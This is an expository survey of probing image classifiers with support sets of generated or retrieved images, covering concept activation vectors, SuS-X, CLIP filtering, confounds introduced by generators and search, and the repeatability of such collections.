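# Probing a vision network's feature space with images generated or retrieved from text, and the validity of such support sets

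## What it means to probe a vision network with pictures found from words

Probing with support sets is a way to find out what an image-recognition network has learned about a visual property that people can name, such as "striped" or "floppy ears". An analyst chooses the property, called the attribute, and types it into an image generator or a web search to get example images, called the support set. The analyst then passes those images through the network to see which internal values they produce.

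The method exists because an ordinary image classifier has no language. It learns from photographs sorted into categories, and the word "dog" is only a name that people attach to one of its outputs, so an analyst can't question it in words about why it labelled a photograph "dog". *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) starts from the problem that the label doesn't show whether the model picked up a wet nose or a floppy ear, or made a lucky guess. To investigate the ears, an analyst can use the words "floppy ears" to generate or retrieve pictures, run those pictures through the network, and compare the resulting values with those for the dog photograph.

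### Feature vectors and nearness

A vision network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the last layer gives one score per category. The values at a chosen layer form a list of numbers called the image's feature vector at that layer. The network up to that layer is a function *f* that maps an image *x* to its feature vector *f*(*x*), which is a point in the layer's feature space. This space has one dimension for each of the layer's values.

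The size of the vector depends on whether the layer's values are kept for every position in the image or averaged over positions. VGG-16, an older network that scans an image with small filters, has a last filtering layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 512 values at each. Writing all of them in one row gives a vector of 100,352 numbers. Averaging over the positions gives 512 numbers but discards where in the picture each response occurred.

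When two images are close together in feature space, the layer's outputs for them are nearly the same, so later layers have little information with which to distinguish them. Researchers therefore treat closeness in feature space as a measure of how similar the images are for the network. They usually measure closeness by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Similarity in feature space can differ greatly from pixel similarity. For example, photographs of elephants in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel but still have nearby feature vectors in a late layer.

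The distance between two images doesn't show why they are close or far apart, though. Two photographs may be neighbours because both contain stripes, or because both contain dry grass. Backgrounds do affect what networks compute. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested a range of vision models on only the backgrounds of images, and every model still classified them correctly more often than the chance rate of 0.1%.

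### Three tools that connect words and images

A text-to-image model produces new pictures from a written prompt. Most of the familiar ones, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real images in small steps and having the model predict the added noise. As *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes, generation starts from pure noise, and at each step the model predicts what noise to remove, until a clear picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into a vector. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), cross-attention layers then combine that vector with the half-finished image, which steers each step towards a picture that fits the description. When the prompt is a single word such as "striped", the model's training and the random starting noise determine the unspecified details, such as what the striped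 thing is and what stands behind it.

An image search returns pictures that already exist. Yang and Wang used both the search engine Bing and Stable Diffusion, and wanted images from either to be strongly relevant to the text. Relevance is a loose requirement, since a shop's photograph of a striped shirt and a picture of a zebra at a waterhole are both relevant to a text about stripes.

CLIP is a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and analysts often use it to sort or filter generated or retrieved images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training step, in which a batch of *N* pairs gives an *N* × *N* table of cosine similarities between images and texts. Training raises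 the *N* entries where image and text belong together and lowers all the others. The score therefore measures how well a text would serve as the image's caption compared with other texts, and does not directly measure a visual property such as stripes. CLIP's shared space is also not the feature space of the classifier under study, so a high CLIP score is evidence about the picture but not, by itself, about anything inside that classifier.

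### "Striped" in four steps

Researchers have used the attribute "striped" as an example since the early work on this kind of probing, usually with the zebra as the category it should matter for. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied the whole procedure to "striped" and 40 other attributes.

The first step is to write the text prompts. Astolfi and colleagues wrote one template for textures and another for objects, and inserted the name of the attribute. In the texture template, they asked for a realistic close-up in natural light, with the attribute filling the frame or dominating the image, and encouraged "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces".

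Three generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, each produced 200 pictures for the prompt. Astolfi and colleagues describe GPT-Image-1 as a multimodal language model, so a generated set does not always come from a diffusion model. For comparison, they had 120 real photographs of each texture from the Describable Textures Dataset, a labelled collection.

Then the pictures go through the network under study. Astolfi and colleagues used VGG-16 and three other classifiers, and recorded the values at two late layers of each. Every picture becomes one point in feature space. The network doesn't change, because the support set is used only to probe it. Yang and Wang set the same condition for their own support sets, which are smaller, typically 5 to 30 images.

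The last step turns the cloud of points into something an analyst can apply to a new image. One option, used by Yang and Wang's method, LVX, is to treat the points as a region and count a new photograph as striped if it falls close to them. The other is to find a direction along which the striped images differ from images of other things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and obtain it from a simple classifier that separates the two groups.

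Finding a direction requires a second group of images, the control set, and the choice of that set affects what the direction means. Kim and colleagues often used random photographs, but a set of striped close-ups differs from those in being close-ups as well as in having stripes. They also tried a stricter comparison, with dotted and meshed textures as the controls for striped ones. Both sets then show patterned surfaces, so that shared property contributes little to the difference between them.

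### From labelled collections to images found from text

Kim and colleagues introduced this way of defining an attribute, with examples that the user supplies, in a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It was appealing because the attribute did not have to be among the network's own categories or in its training data. Most of their examples came from collections labelled by hand. For one category, "dumbbell", they took 30 pictures per attribute from an image search engine, so retrieved sets have been used since TCAV was introduced.

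Labelled collections remained the usual source for some years. The most common one, Broden, merges four datasets and has labels for over 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that analysts chose images almost entirely according to which ones had labels. To study an attribute that nobody had labelled, analysts had to gather pictures for it themselves, and labelling is expensive. More than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many classifiers, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model of that name.

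Vision-language models made probing easier. Astolfi and colleagues describe one line of work that needs no example pictures. Text2Concept (2023) takes CLIP's vector for a phrase and uses a fitted linear map between CLIP's space and the classifier's feature space. In the other line of work, a machine supplies the example pictures. Astolfi and colleagues generated the images for an attribute in five to ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. That is fast enough for an analyst to try any attribute that has a name, including ones that no dataset covers.

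### Separating, representing and using an attribute

Suppose striped images and control images fall in different parts of the feature space. An analyst might conclude that the network's features separate these two sets of images, that the network represents stripes, or that it uses stripes to classify an image as a zebra. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

It is easy to find a direction that separates two groups of images. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV. This is partly because, with thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen images, some direction will nearly always divide the two groups. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports classifiers for 148 attributes, each fitted with 50 images per group, and every classifier separated its training images without error. Accuracy on new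 images is better evidence, because a the division that fits only the training images will fail on them. It shows that the two groups differ in some regular way, but it doesn't identify the difference.

If we say that the network represents stripes, we are saying that the difference the probe detects is the stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe's accuracy supports this kind of claim. They trained an ordinary probe for an attribute, collected images that lacked the attribute but that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with only those images as positive examples. Although none of its training images had the attribute, the second probe still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, though some similarity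 is to be expected because the ordinary probe selected the images for the other one. The result weakens the case for treating high accuracy as proof of representation, because much of that accuracy can come from things that merely accompany the attribute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with text, where one can seldom tell whether a probe tracks the intended feature or another that happened to accompany it in the training examples.

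Researchers disagree about what "represent" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conceptions on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, if that information is useful or in a usable form, or if the system uses it. Carrying information is a very weak condition. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains what neuroscientists mean by "decoding from the retina": a powerful enough decoder can recover objects from the retina's signals, yet the retina does not recognise objects. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, makes use part of the definition, so a network could not represent stripes without using them. The intermediate conception is the most practical for probing with support sets. Under this conception, the network represents stripes if its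 feature vector changes in a regular and easily readable way when stripes appear or disappear and the rest of the image stays the same. Good separation is compatible with this but does not show it.

Showing that a network uses information requires another kind of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear example in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each. In its final layers, a simple classifier could predict the total count from the vectors of the object patches with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those vectors with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change.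 Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend this kind of test, in which researchers remove or alter the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

Huang and Chang also found the reverse in the middle layers, where swapping the vector of an object patch changed the answer even though the classifier could read the count from such vectors only poorly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use an attribute. The order still holds for positive claims, because an intervention is only as specific as what it alters. If the "striped" direction also contains dry grass, moving an image along it and seeing the zebra score rise does not show which of the two mattered. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that an attribute the model never used can appear important merely because it correlates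 with one the model did use.

### The validity question

Typing "striped" into an image generator or search engine produces a sample of the images associated with that word. The central problem of the method is that these images may differ from others in more than their stripes, while a claim about the attribute concerns images that differ only in being striped.

An analyst can compare the average of *f*(*x*) over the support set with its average over the control set. But isolating the attribute would mean averaging the difference *f*(*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁻) over matched pairs, where *x*⁺ is an image with stripes and *x*⁻ is an image of the same scene without them. The two results are sure to agree only if everything else that affects the feature vector is distributed alike in the two sets. Any other property that is more common in the support set is a confound, and its effect on the features is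 wrongly attributed to the attribute. The validity of a support set therefore depends on how much of the region or direction it yields is due to the attribute rather than to confounds.

The prompt used by Astolfi and colleagues introduces some possible confounds, since it specifies close-ups, natural light and rich colour as well as stripes. Other confounds come from features that occur together in the world. *ICON decomposition* cites an experiment on photographs of celebrities in which beards and neckties both appeared almost exclusively on men, and the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) stresses that a CAV's name comes only from the label on its images.

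Hand-labelled support sets have this problem too. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 attributes in the same network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, both hand-labelled collections. Both sets of CAVs detected their attributes reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same attribute was below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Careful human labelling establishes that the attribute is in the picture but does not control what else is in it. When images are gathered from a phrase, even the presence of the attribute is uncertain until someone has checked.

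## Collecting the images from a generator or a search engine

To build a support set for "striped", an analyst writes a query, sends it to an image generator or search engine, decides how many images to collect, and discards the unsuitable ones. Each of these choices affects what the images have in common besides being striped.

### Wording the query

The shortest query is the bare name of the attribute. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) used six such names in *Visual-TCAV*: "pews", "fresco", "arches", "sky", "pipes" and "brass". Their method extends TCAV by mapping where in an image a network responds to an attribute and estimating how much the attribute contributes to a prediction. They generated 200 images per name with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its default settings, then removed errors and artifacts by hand. A bare name can be ambiguous. "Pipes" may produce plumbing, organ pipes or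 smoking pipes, and "brass" may produce sheet metal or a trumpet, so someone has to check which sense the images show.

A template puts the name into a fixed phrase. *SuS-X* (Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta, 2022) built support sets from category names to improve CLIP's classifications, using "A photo of a" followed by the name as the default query. This works for nouns, but an adjective such as "striped" needs a noun after it, and that noun affects the whole picture. "A striped surface" and "a striped animal" produce very different images.

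Longer templates specify more of the picture. Besides the texture template that produced their striped images, Astolfi and colleagues wrote one for objects. It describes a realistic photo of the object "shown clearly in action and in its natural setting", but also with "minimal background distractions". These requirements conflict because a natural setting is a background. A fixed template makes support sets for different attributes easier to compare, but it gives every image in a set the same framing, which is a possible confound.

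The third option is to have a language model write many different prompts. Udandarao and colleagues asked GPT-3 questions such as "What does a striped texture look like?" and used the answers as prompts for Stable Diffusion. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, had Llama-2 write some captions from the category name alone, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom", and others from the name plus either a randomly chosen background, such as a garden or a forest, or a spatial relation, such as "next to". Random backgrounds are useful for probing because they keep any single setting from accompanying the attribute in every image. However, GPT-4 had proposed the backgrounds to suit the category names, so flowers still appeared in places typical of flowers. An analyst who uses this technique should draw the backgrounds of the control images from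 the same list.

Udandarao and colleagues measured how much the wording changes the variety of the images. They encoded the images of each ImageNet category with CLIP and defined diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. For generated images, diversity was 0.17 with the template and 0.20 with the GPT-3 prompts; for retrieved images, it was 0.28 and 0.32. The source mattered more than the wording, since even retrieval with the template gave more variety than generation with the GPT-3 prompts. These figures are rough, because Udandarao and colleagues themselves argue that CLIP's similarities between two images are poorly calibrated. CLIP's training fits image vectors to text vectors and constrains the distances between images only indirectly.

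More variety did not always improve classification. Averaged over 19 datasets, the GPT-3 prompts raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with generated images but lowered it by 0.7 points with retrieved ones.

### Three sources of images

A text-to-image model can supply images even of combinations that few people have photographed, such as a striped elephant. The images depend on the prompt and on the generation settings. The most important setting is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. A high scale makes the images fit the prompt closely but vary less. Udandarao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a guidance scale of 9.5 and 85 denoising steps, while Geng and colleagues used version 1.5 with a scale of 2.0 and 50 steps. The same prompt could therefore give noticeably different support sets in the two studies.

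A web search engine returns mostly photographs, and its operator does not fully disclose how they are ranked. Researchers who use search engines tend to collect few images and choose them by eye. De Santis and colleagues used 30 search-engine images per attribute. Astolfi and colleagues collected images by hand for eight attributes, including "leopard print" and "sphere", and tried to cover a diverse range.

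The third source is a large collection of captioned images that the analyst searches with CLIP. The usual one is LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions. Udandarao and colleagues encoded each query with CLIP's text encoder, ranked the images in LAION-5B by similarity to the query, and kept the top *N*. They used an approximate nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds most of the closest vectors without comparing the query with all of the billions stored.

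Geng and colleagues compared this with a simpler search that takes every image whose caption contains the name. Caption matching works well for things that people mention in captions, such as "fire lily". It works less well for a property such as "lined texture", because people seldom describe a photograph that way. For such cases, they collected the *k* images closest to the query and also the *k* images whose captions were closest to it:

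*S*(*q*) = top-*k* by CLIP(image, *q*) ∪ top-*k* by CLIP(caption, *q*)

They tried both searches on each of their five classification tasks and kept the one that gave better accuracy on validation images. Caption matching worked better for aircraft and flowers, and the CLIP search worked better for textures, cars and ImageNet's general categories. Most attributes that analysts probe for are more like the textures, so analysts will usually need the CLIP search.

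### What SuS-X contributes to probing

In few-shot classification, the support set is the handful of labelled examples a model has for each category. Udandarao and colleagues build a support set without examples from the task itself. They turn each of *C* category names into one or more prompts, generate or retrieve *N* images per category, and label each image with its category name. CLIP's image encoder then computes a feature vector for each of the *N* × *C* images, without any training. To classify a new image, the method compares it with all the support images and adds their labels, weighted by similarity, to CLIP's ordinary scores for the category names.

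Average accuracy over the 19 datasets rose from 52.3% for CLIP alone to 56.9% with retrieved support sets and 56.7% with generated ones. Most of the gain came from better text. Udandarao and colleagues reached 55.8% without any support images, using GPT-3's descriptions only as text for CLIP to compare with the image being classified, so the support images added about one percentage point.

An analyst can use the same collection procedure for probing, with the network under study in place of CLIP's encoder, but classification accuracy is no longer a suitable measure of success. A classifier may benefit from anything that distinguishes its categories, so a support set for "zebra" in which every animal stands in dry grass can raise accuracy if the test photographs also show dry grass. In a support set for "striped", the grass would be a confound. The accuracy of SuS-X therefore shows that images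 collected using a category's name carry useful information about the category, but not that this information concerns any particular attribute.

### How many images to collect

Published support sets vary widely in size. De Santis and colleagues used 30 images per attribute from search engines, 120 from the Describable Textures Dataset and 200 from Stable Diffusion, and compared them with a control set of 500 random images. They consider 30 reasonable because they tested how stable their results were. In SuS-X, the number of images per category ranged from one for scenes to 79 for aircraft, with four for textures.

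Using more images makes a result more stable but not more valid. Suppose the average feature vector of the support set differs from that of the control set by *a* + *b*, where *a* is the effect of the attribute and *b* is the combined effect of all confounds. If the images are independent draws from the same query, random scatter around *a* + *b* shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of images. But *b* stays the same, so an analyst who repeats the analysis with large support sets can get nearly the same wrong direction each time.

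Udandarao and colleagues observed something similar in classification. They built support sets of 1 to 100 images per category, three times for each size. Larger sets helped with textures and artistic renderings of objects, but not with flowers or recognising the country where a photograph was taken. They argue that more images help when the support set resembles the images to be classified, and hurt when it differs from them in lighting, backgrounds or other objects present.

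The sources also differ in how many images they can provide. Geng and colleagues searched 2 billion captions for the names of aircraft models and, after filtering, had 139,000 images for 100 models, which is plenty for probing. For a rare attribute, a search may find only a few dozen good matches, and a larger *N* then adds images that fit less well. A generator has no such limit but takes longer. Udandarao and colleagues needed about 60 seconds to generate the support images for one ImageNet category and about 2 seconds to retrieve them.

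### Filtering with CLIP

CLIP filtering is the standard automatic way to remove images that do not show the attribute. Geng and colleagues scored each image *x* against several sentences *t* containing the category's name, such as "a photo of a dog", and kept the highest similarity:

*s*(*x*) = max over *t* of cos(CLIP(*x*), CLIP(*t*))

They then kept the 30% of images with the highest scores in each category. An analyst can instead keep every image that scores above a fixed threshold. Keeping a fixed share retains bad images when most of the set is bad, but a fixed threshold may leave almost no images for an attribute that CLIP generally scores low.

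Either rule will remove many plain mismatches, such as an image labelled "dog" that contains no dog, but neither reliably catches errors in detail. Geng and colleagues found three generated images for "flute" that were obviously wrong to a human viewer but had CLIP scores of 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263. The cutoff for the top 30% of retrieved flute photographs was 0.249, so the malformed flutes would have passed that filter too. On average, generated images scored at least as high as retrieved ones. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so CLIP scores are not a fully independent check on its images.

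A similarity threshold also can't remove a confound. The score is a single number for the whole picture, so a zebra in dry grass matches "striped" very well despite the grass. If CLIP has learned to associate an attribute with its usual surroundings, filtering may even favour images that show both, making the confound more common.

De Santis and colleagues filtered the images by eye. A person can catch a malformed flute or an image that shows the wrong sense of "pipes", but another person may reject different images, so it helps to record the rejection rule and how many images it removed.

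### Generated against retrieved images as training data

Geng and colleagues compared generated and retrieved images most directly, although they studied them as training data for classifiers. Earlier studies had reported that classifiers improved when trained on generated images chosen for the task, but had compared these with real images that were not chosen for it. For each task, Geng and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from the model's training data, LAION-2B, which is the English-language part of LAION-5B. Any advantage of the generated images would then have to come from the generator.

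Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on either generated or retrieved images and tested it on five recognition tasks: general ImageNet categories, textures, aircraft models, car models and types of flower. One test was linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the encoder's feature vectors. On aircraft, linear-probing accuracy rose from 64.9% before fine-tuning to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. Matching the accuracy reached with 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. On textures, the encoder's accuracy when classifying from category names alone rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images, but fell again when more were added. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. A mixture of the two, tested on aircraft, did worse than retrieved images alone.

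To find out why, they added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the generator's artifacts but kept most of the original content. On aircraft, even a little of this treatment reduced accuracy, so artifacts are part of the cause. Content also matters, because heavily treated images still gave better results than images generated from text. For example, a real Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number.

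This result bears on probing only indirectly. Training fits the network to the images, so a classifier trained on aircraft with the wrong number of engines learns that error. Probing does not change the network, and a support set for "has engines" may work even if the number is wrong. A support set also has to isolate an attribute, which can conflict with a training set's need to cover the full variety of a category. Geng and colleagues found that retrieved aircraft images remained better than generated ones even after the treatment had damaged the details that identify the aircraft model, and they suspect that the overall composition of the pictures was responsible. Composition that helps a classifier recognise aircraft could be a confound in a support set for one of their parts.

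Newer generators have not closed the gap. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images from thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real images. Each training set had 100,000 images covering 200 ImageNet categories. When the prompts were category names, accuracy tended to fall as the generators became more recent, even though the newer models follow prompts better and score higher on a CLIP-based measure of fit. Object detection showed the same trend. Average precision, the standard score for that task, was 20.2 with real training images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

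Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a loss of variety. They measured coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image close by in CLIP's feature space, and found that higher coverage went with better accuracy. Detailed captions improved both. But a language model wrote those captions from real photographs, and an analyst who already has suitable photographs has less need of a generator. The captions also did little to improve the images' poor fine texture. Part of the loss of texture occurs in the component that turns a diffusion model's compressed output into pixels. When they passed real photographs through that component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the results, accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

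One of their comparisons is closer to probing, because it applies classifiers trained on real photographs to generated images. These classifiers recognised the generated images fairly well, and much better than classifiers trained on generated images recognised real ones. A network trained on photographs can therefore usually respond to a generated picture as an example of its category. But a support set of 200 such pictures may occupy only a small part of the region that real examples fill. The effect was strongest with short prompts, so a bare name that was adequate for a 2022 generator may give a narrower set with a current one. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested category names, however, and attribute names could behave differently.

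### Access and repeatability

To repeat a published study, an analyst needs the same images or a way to obtain them again. Obtaining them again through web search is becoming harder. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025, three months after announcing the decision (PPC Land, *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*, 2025), so scripts that collected support images through them no longer work.

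Google is withdrawing the service that returns its web and image search results to programs. Its documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*, states that the service is closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. According to Google's 2026 announcement, *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, new search engines on its platform can cover at most 50 chosen websites, and customers who need to search the whole web must apply for a separate product. Analysts can still search by hand in a browser, but a later search will not return the same set because the results change over time.

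LAION-5B has also changed. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material, and LAION took it offline. LAION (2024) reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 suspect links and many millions of other entries. One of its two versions also leaves out most sexual content, and users must state their affiliation to get access. Both versions are subsets of the original, so the top *N* results for a query may differ from those in a 2022 study. Results may also differ because the dataset consists of links, and images disappear from the web.

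Searching LAION-5B with CLIP also requires an index. LAION's *CLIP-Retrieval Update* (2023) announced a free one with a public search page, but in January 2024 a user reported on GitHub that the LAION-5B search was down. Researchers can build their own index, but this takes considerable computation. For the captions of LAION-2B, Geng and colleagues needed about 2 hours on 100 graphics processors to compute the vectors and 12 hours on 128 processor cores to build the index.

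With generators, repeatability depends on whether the model's weights are public. An analyst can keep a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, with the same prompt, settings, software and random seed, produce nearly the same images years later. GPT-Image-1, which Astolfi and colleagues used alongside two open models, runs only on OpenAI's servers. The operator of a closed model can withdraw it, or change it without renaming it, in which case the same prompt may produce different images.

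Publishing the images is the surest remedy for all three sources, because others can then rerun the probe on the same support set even if the source has since changed or disappeared. Astolfi and colleagues released their generated sets, and Geng and colleagues released more than a terabyte of generated images.

| Source | Reasons to use it | Reasons against it | Repeating the collection later |
|---|---|---|---|
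| Text-to-image model | Unlimited images for any attribute with a name; prompts can vary the background and framing | Less variety, wrong details and poor fine texture; short prompts work worse with newer models | Feasible with open weights and saved prompts, seeds and settings; uncertain with a closed model |
| Web search engine | Real photographs, including recent ones; practical for a few dozen images chosen by eye | Undisclosed ranking; little control over what else is in the picture | Difficult, because results change and the interfaces for programs are closing |
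| CLIP search of a captioned collection | Real photographs with more variety; a known ranking rule; finds properties that captions rarely mention | Limited supply for rare attributes; CLIP's errors affect the selection; an index is costly to build | Feasible with the same dataset version and index, except for dead links |

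## What the images show besides the attribute

A support set for "striped" can go wrong in three ways. Some of the images may have no stripes, and an analyst can discard those. All of the images may show the same kind of stripe, such as broad black and white bands. Discarding images doesn't fix this, so the analyst has to get other kinds of stripes from new prompts or another source. Or the stripes may appear with something else, such as dry grass, that the control images lack. The analyst can then use either images of striped things in other places or control images that also show dry grass.

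### Details that the generator fills in

A prompt specifies only part of an image, and the generator fills in the rest. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, call these additions hallucinations when they come from the model's biases rather than the prompt. In attribute hallucination, an object gets a property that nobody requested, so "a wedding cake" may always come out white, tall and tiered. A generator can also add objects, such as oranges to "a bowl of apples" or a rider to "a horse", and relations, so "a man and a dog" may always show the man walking the dog on a leash. Most evaluations miss these additions because they check only whether the requested things are present.

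Kasaei and Rohban give no measurements, and their definition applies to one image at a time. Under it, any white cake counts as a hallucination, although every cake has some colour. For a support set, the frequency of the detail matters. A few white cakes do little harm, but if all 200 are white, the set represents white things as much as wedding cakes.

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured how often generators fall back on such defaults. They took 30 everyday objects and wrote 930 prompts that mention an object without describing it, such as "A table in a living room". Another 14,641 prompts add one attribute, such as "metal". Four generators produced images for both kinds, and a vision-language model estimated how likely each image was to show a wooden table, a metal table, a glass table and so on. For a prompt *p* and an attribute *a*, the score is

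*S*(*p*, *a*) = mean estimate for *a* − mean estimate for the other attributes of the same type

A score above zero means that *a* appears more than its alternatives. When the prompt did not describe the object, all four generators favoured wooden tables, passenger aeroplanes and perched birds, but they could produce glass tables, military aeroplanes and flying birds when prompted for them. The analyst can therefore correct such defaults fairly easily by naming the alternatives in the prompts.

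The defaults largely follow the training images. For a generator trained on a known dataset, Teotia and colleagues computed the same scores on the generated and training images and found a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were one exception. They were fairly common in the training data, but the generator seldom produced them unless prompted to.

Some requests had no effect or the wrong one. Most of the generators confused "open" with "closed" when the prompt specified one of them, although both states appeared when the prompt mentioned neither. For such an attribute, an analyst may get better results by generating images from a prompt that omits it and sorting them afterwards. All four generators also drew pillows when the prompt asked for a bed "without pillows". A control set generated from "a shirt without stripes" may well contain stripes for the same reason, so "a plain shirt" is a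 safer prompt.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, investigated when unrequested details take shape during generation. They recorded the internal values of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of its 28 denoising steps, and trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from those values. Half of the 6,000 test questions concerned details the prompt had left open, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while those about textures, colours and clothing improved much more.

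This suggests that the setting and framing, which are common confounds, are largely fixed while the picture is still mostly noise, so an analyst who wants to vary them has to do so from the first step. The evidence is less clear for textures and colours, because a poor answer at step 6 may mean only that the language model could not read information already there. The study also covers only one generator and does not measure how often any default occurs.

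In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) traced these choices mainly to the network's self-attention layers, where parts of the half-finished picture influence one another. In many diffusion models, the prompt enters elsewhere, through cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues changed the choices by intervening in a few layers, which analysts can also do if they use a generator with public weights.

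### Pairings that resist new wording

Naming an alternative works less well when the alternative conflicts with a strong association. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) observe in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* that "a duck" almost always comes with water and "a polar bear" with snow. An analyst who generates ducks to represent "webbed feet" will therefore get water in nearly every picture. Asking for an unusual setting may not help, since the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often yields a butterfly on a flower.

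Huberman and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction: two things can occur together, but the generator associates one of them with a third thing that conflicts with the other. In the example, it associates the butterfly with a flower, which conflicts with the hive. They also examined attention maps, which show where each word affects the picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" affected the wolf's mouth but also the moon, which the prompt does not mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect, and the dart did not replace the pen.

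Huberman and colleagues' remedy uses the order in which details form. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the generator settled within the first few steps on a night scene with a moon. They instead began with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switched to the full prompt later. The daylight remained, and the animals became a wolf and a bat. A language model writes the substitute prompts and determines when to switch. An analyst could use the same technique to put an attribute in surroundings where it seldom appears.

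In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) took 113 pairs of things that seldom occur together, had a language model construct a common counterpart for each pair, and generated images of both with ten open models. A vision-language model then scored the images from 0 to 1 on whether both things were present and correctly related. Each model's average score was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones.

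Current generators can produce most unusual pairs of object and attribute, so a request for a striped elephant is reasonable. But the failures are unlikely to be random. If an analyst asks for stripes on ten kinds of object and then discards the images without stripes, the objects that usually have stripes will make up a larger share of the final set than of the prompts. Counting the remaining images of each object would show the size of this imbalance.

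The main part of the same benchmark is harder, with prompts that change a law of nature and state the visible result. The open models' scores fell from 0.74–0.88 on ordinary scenes to 0.29–0.44 on altered ones, and four closed models fell from above 0.9 to about 0.65. Support sets seldom need such scenes, but one follow-up test is useful for wording prompts. Lei and colleagues replaced the name of the key object or attribute with a description, and every open model's score rose by 0.01 to 0.09. Using a thing's usual name therefore seems to add some of its usual surroundings to the image, though avoiding the name removes only a small part of the problem.

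### Attributes on the wrong object

A prompt for a striped cup beside a plain vase can produce a striped vase. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators for 27 kinds of error, including attaching an attribute to the wrong object. Each kind had 25 to 30 prompts written to provoke it, and people judged the resulting images. The table gives the percentage of images judged correct for three sorts of attribute, and for prompts that say something should be absent.

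| Generator | Colour | Texture | Shape | Something absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 93 | 43 | 60 | 25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97 | 63 | 50 | 46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 93 | 53 | 30 | 46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 97 | 37 | 30 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 40 | 23 | 3 | 46 |

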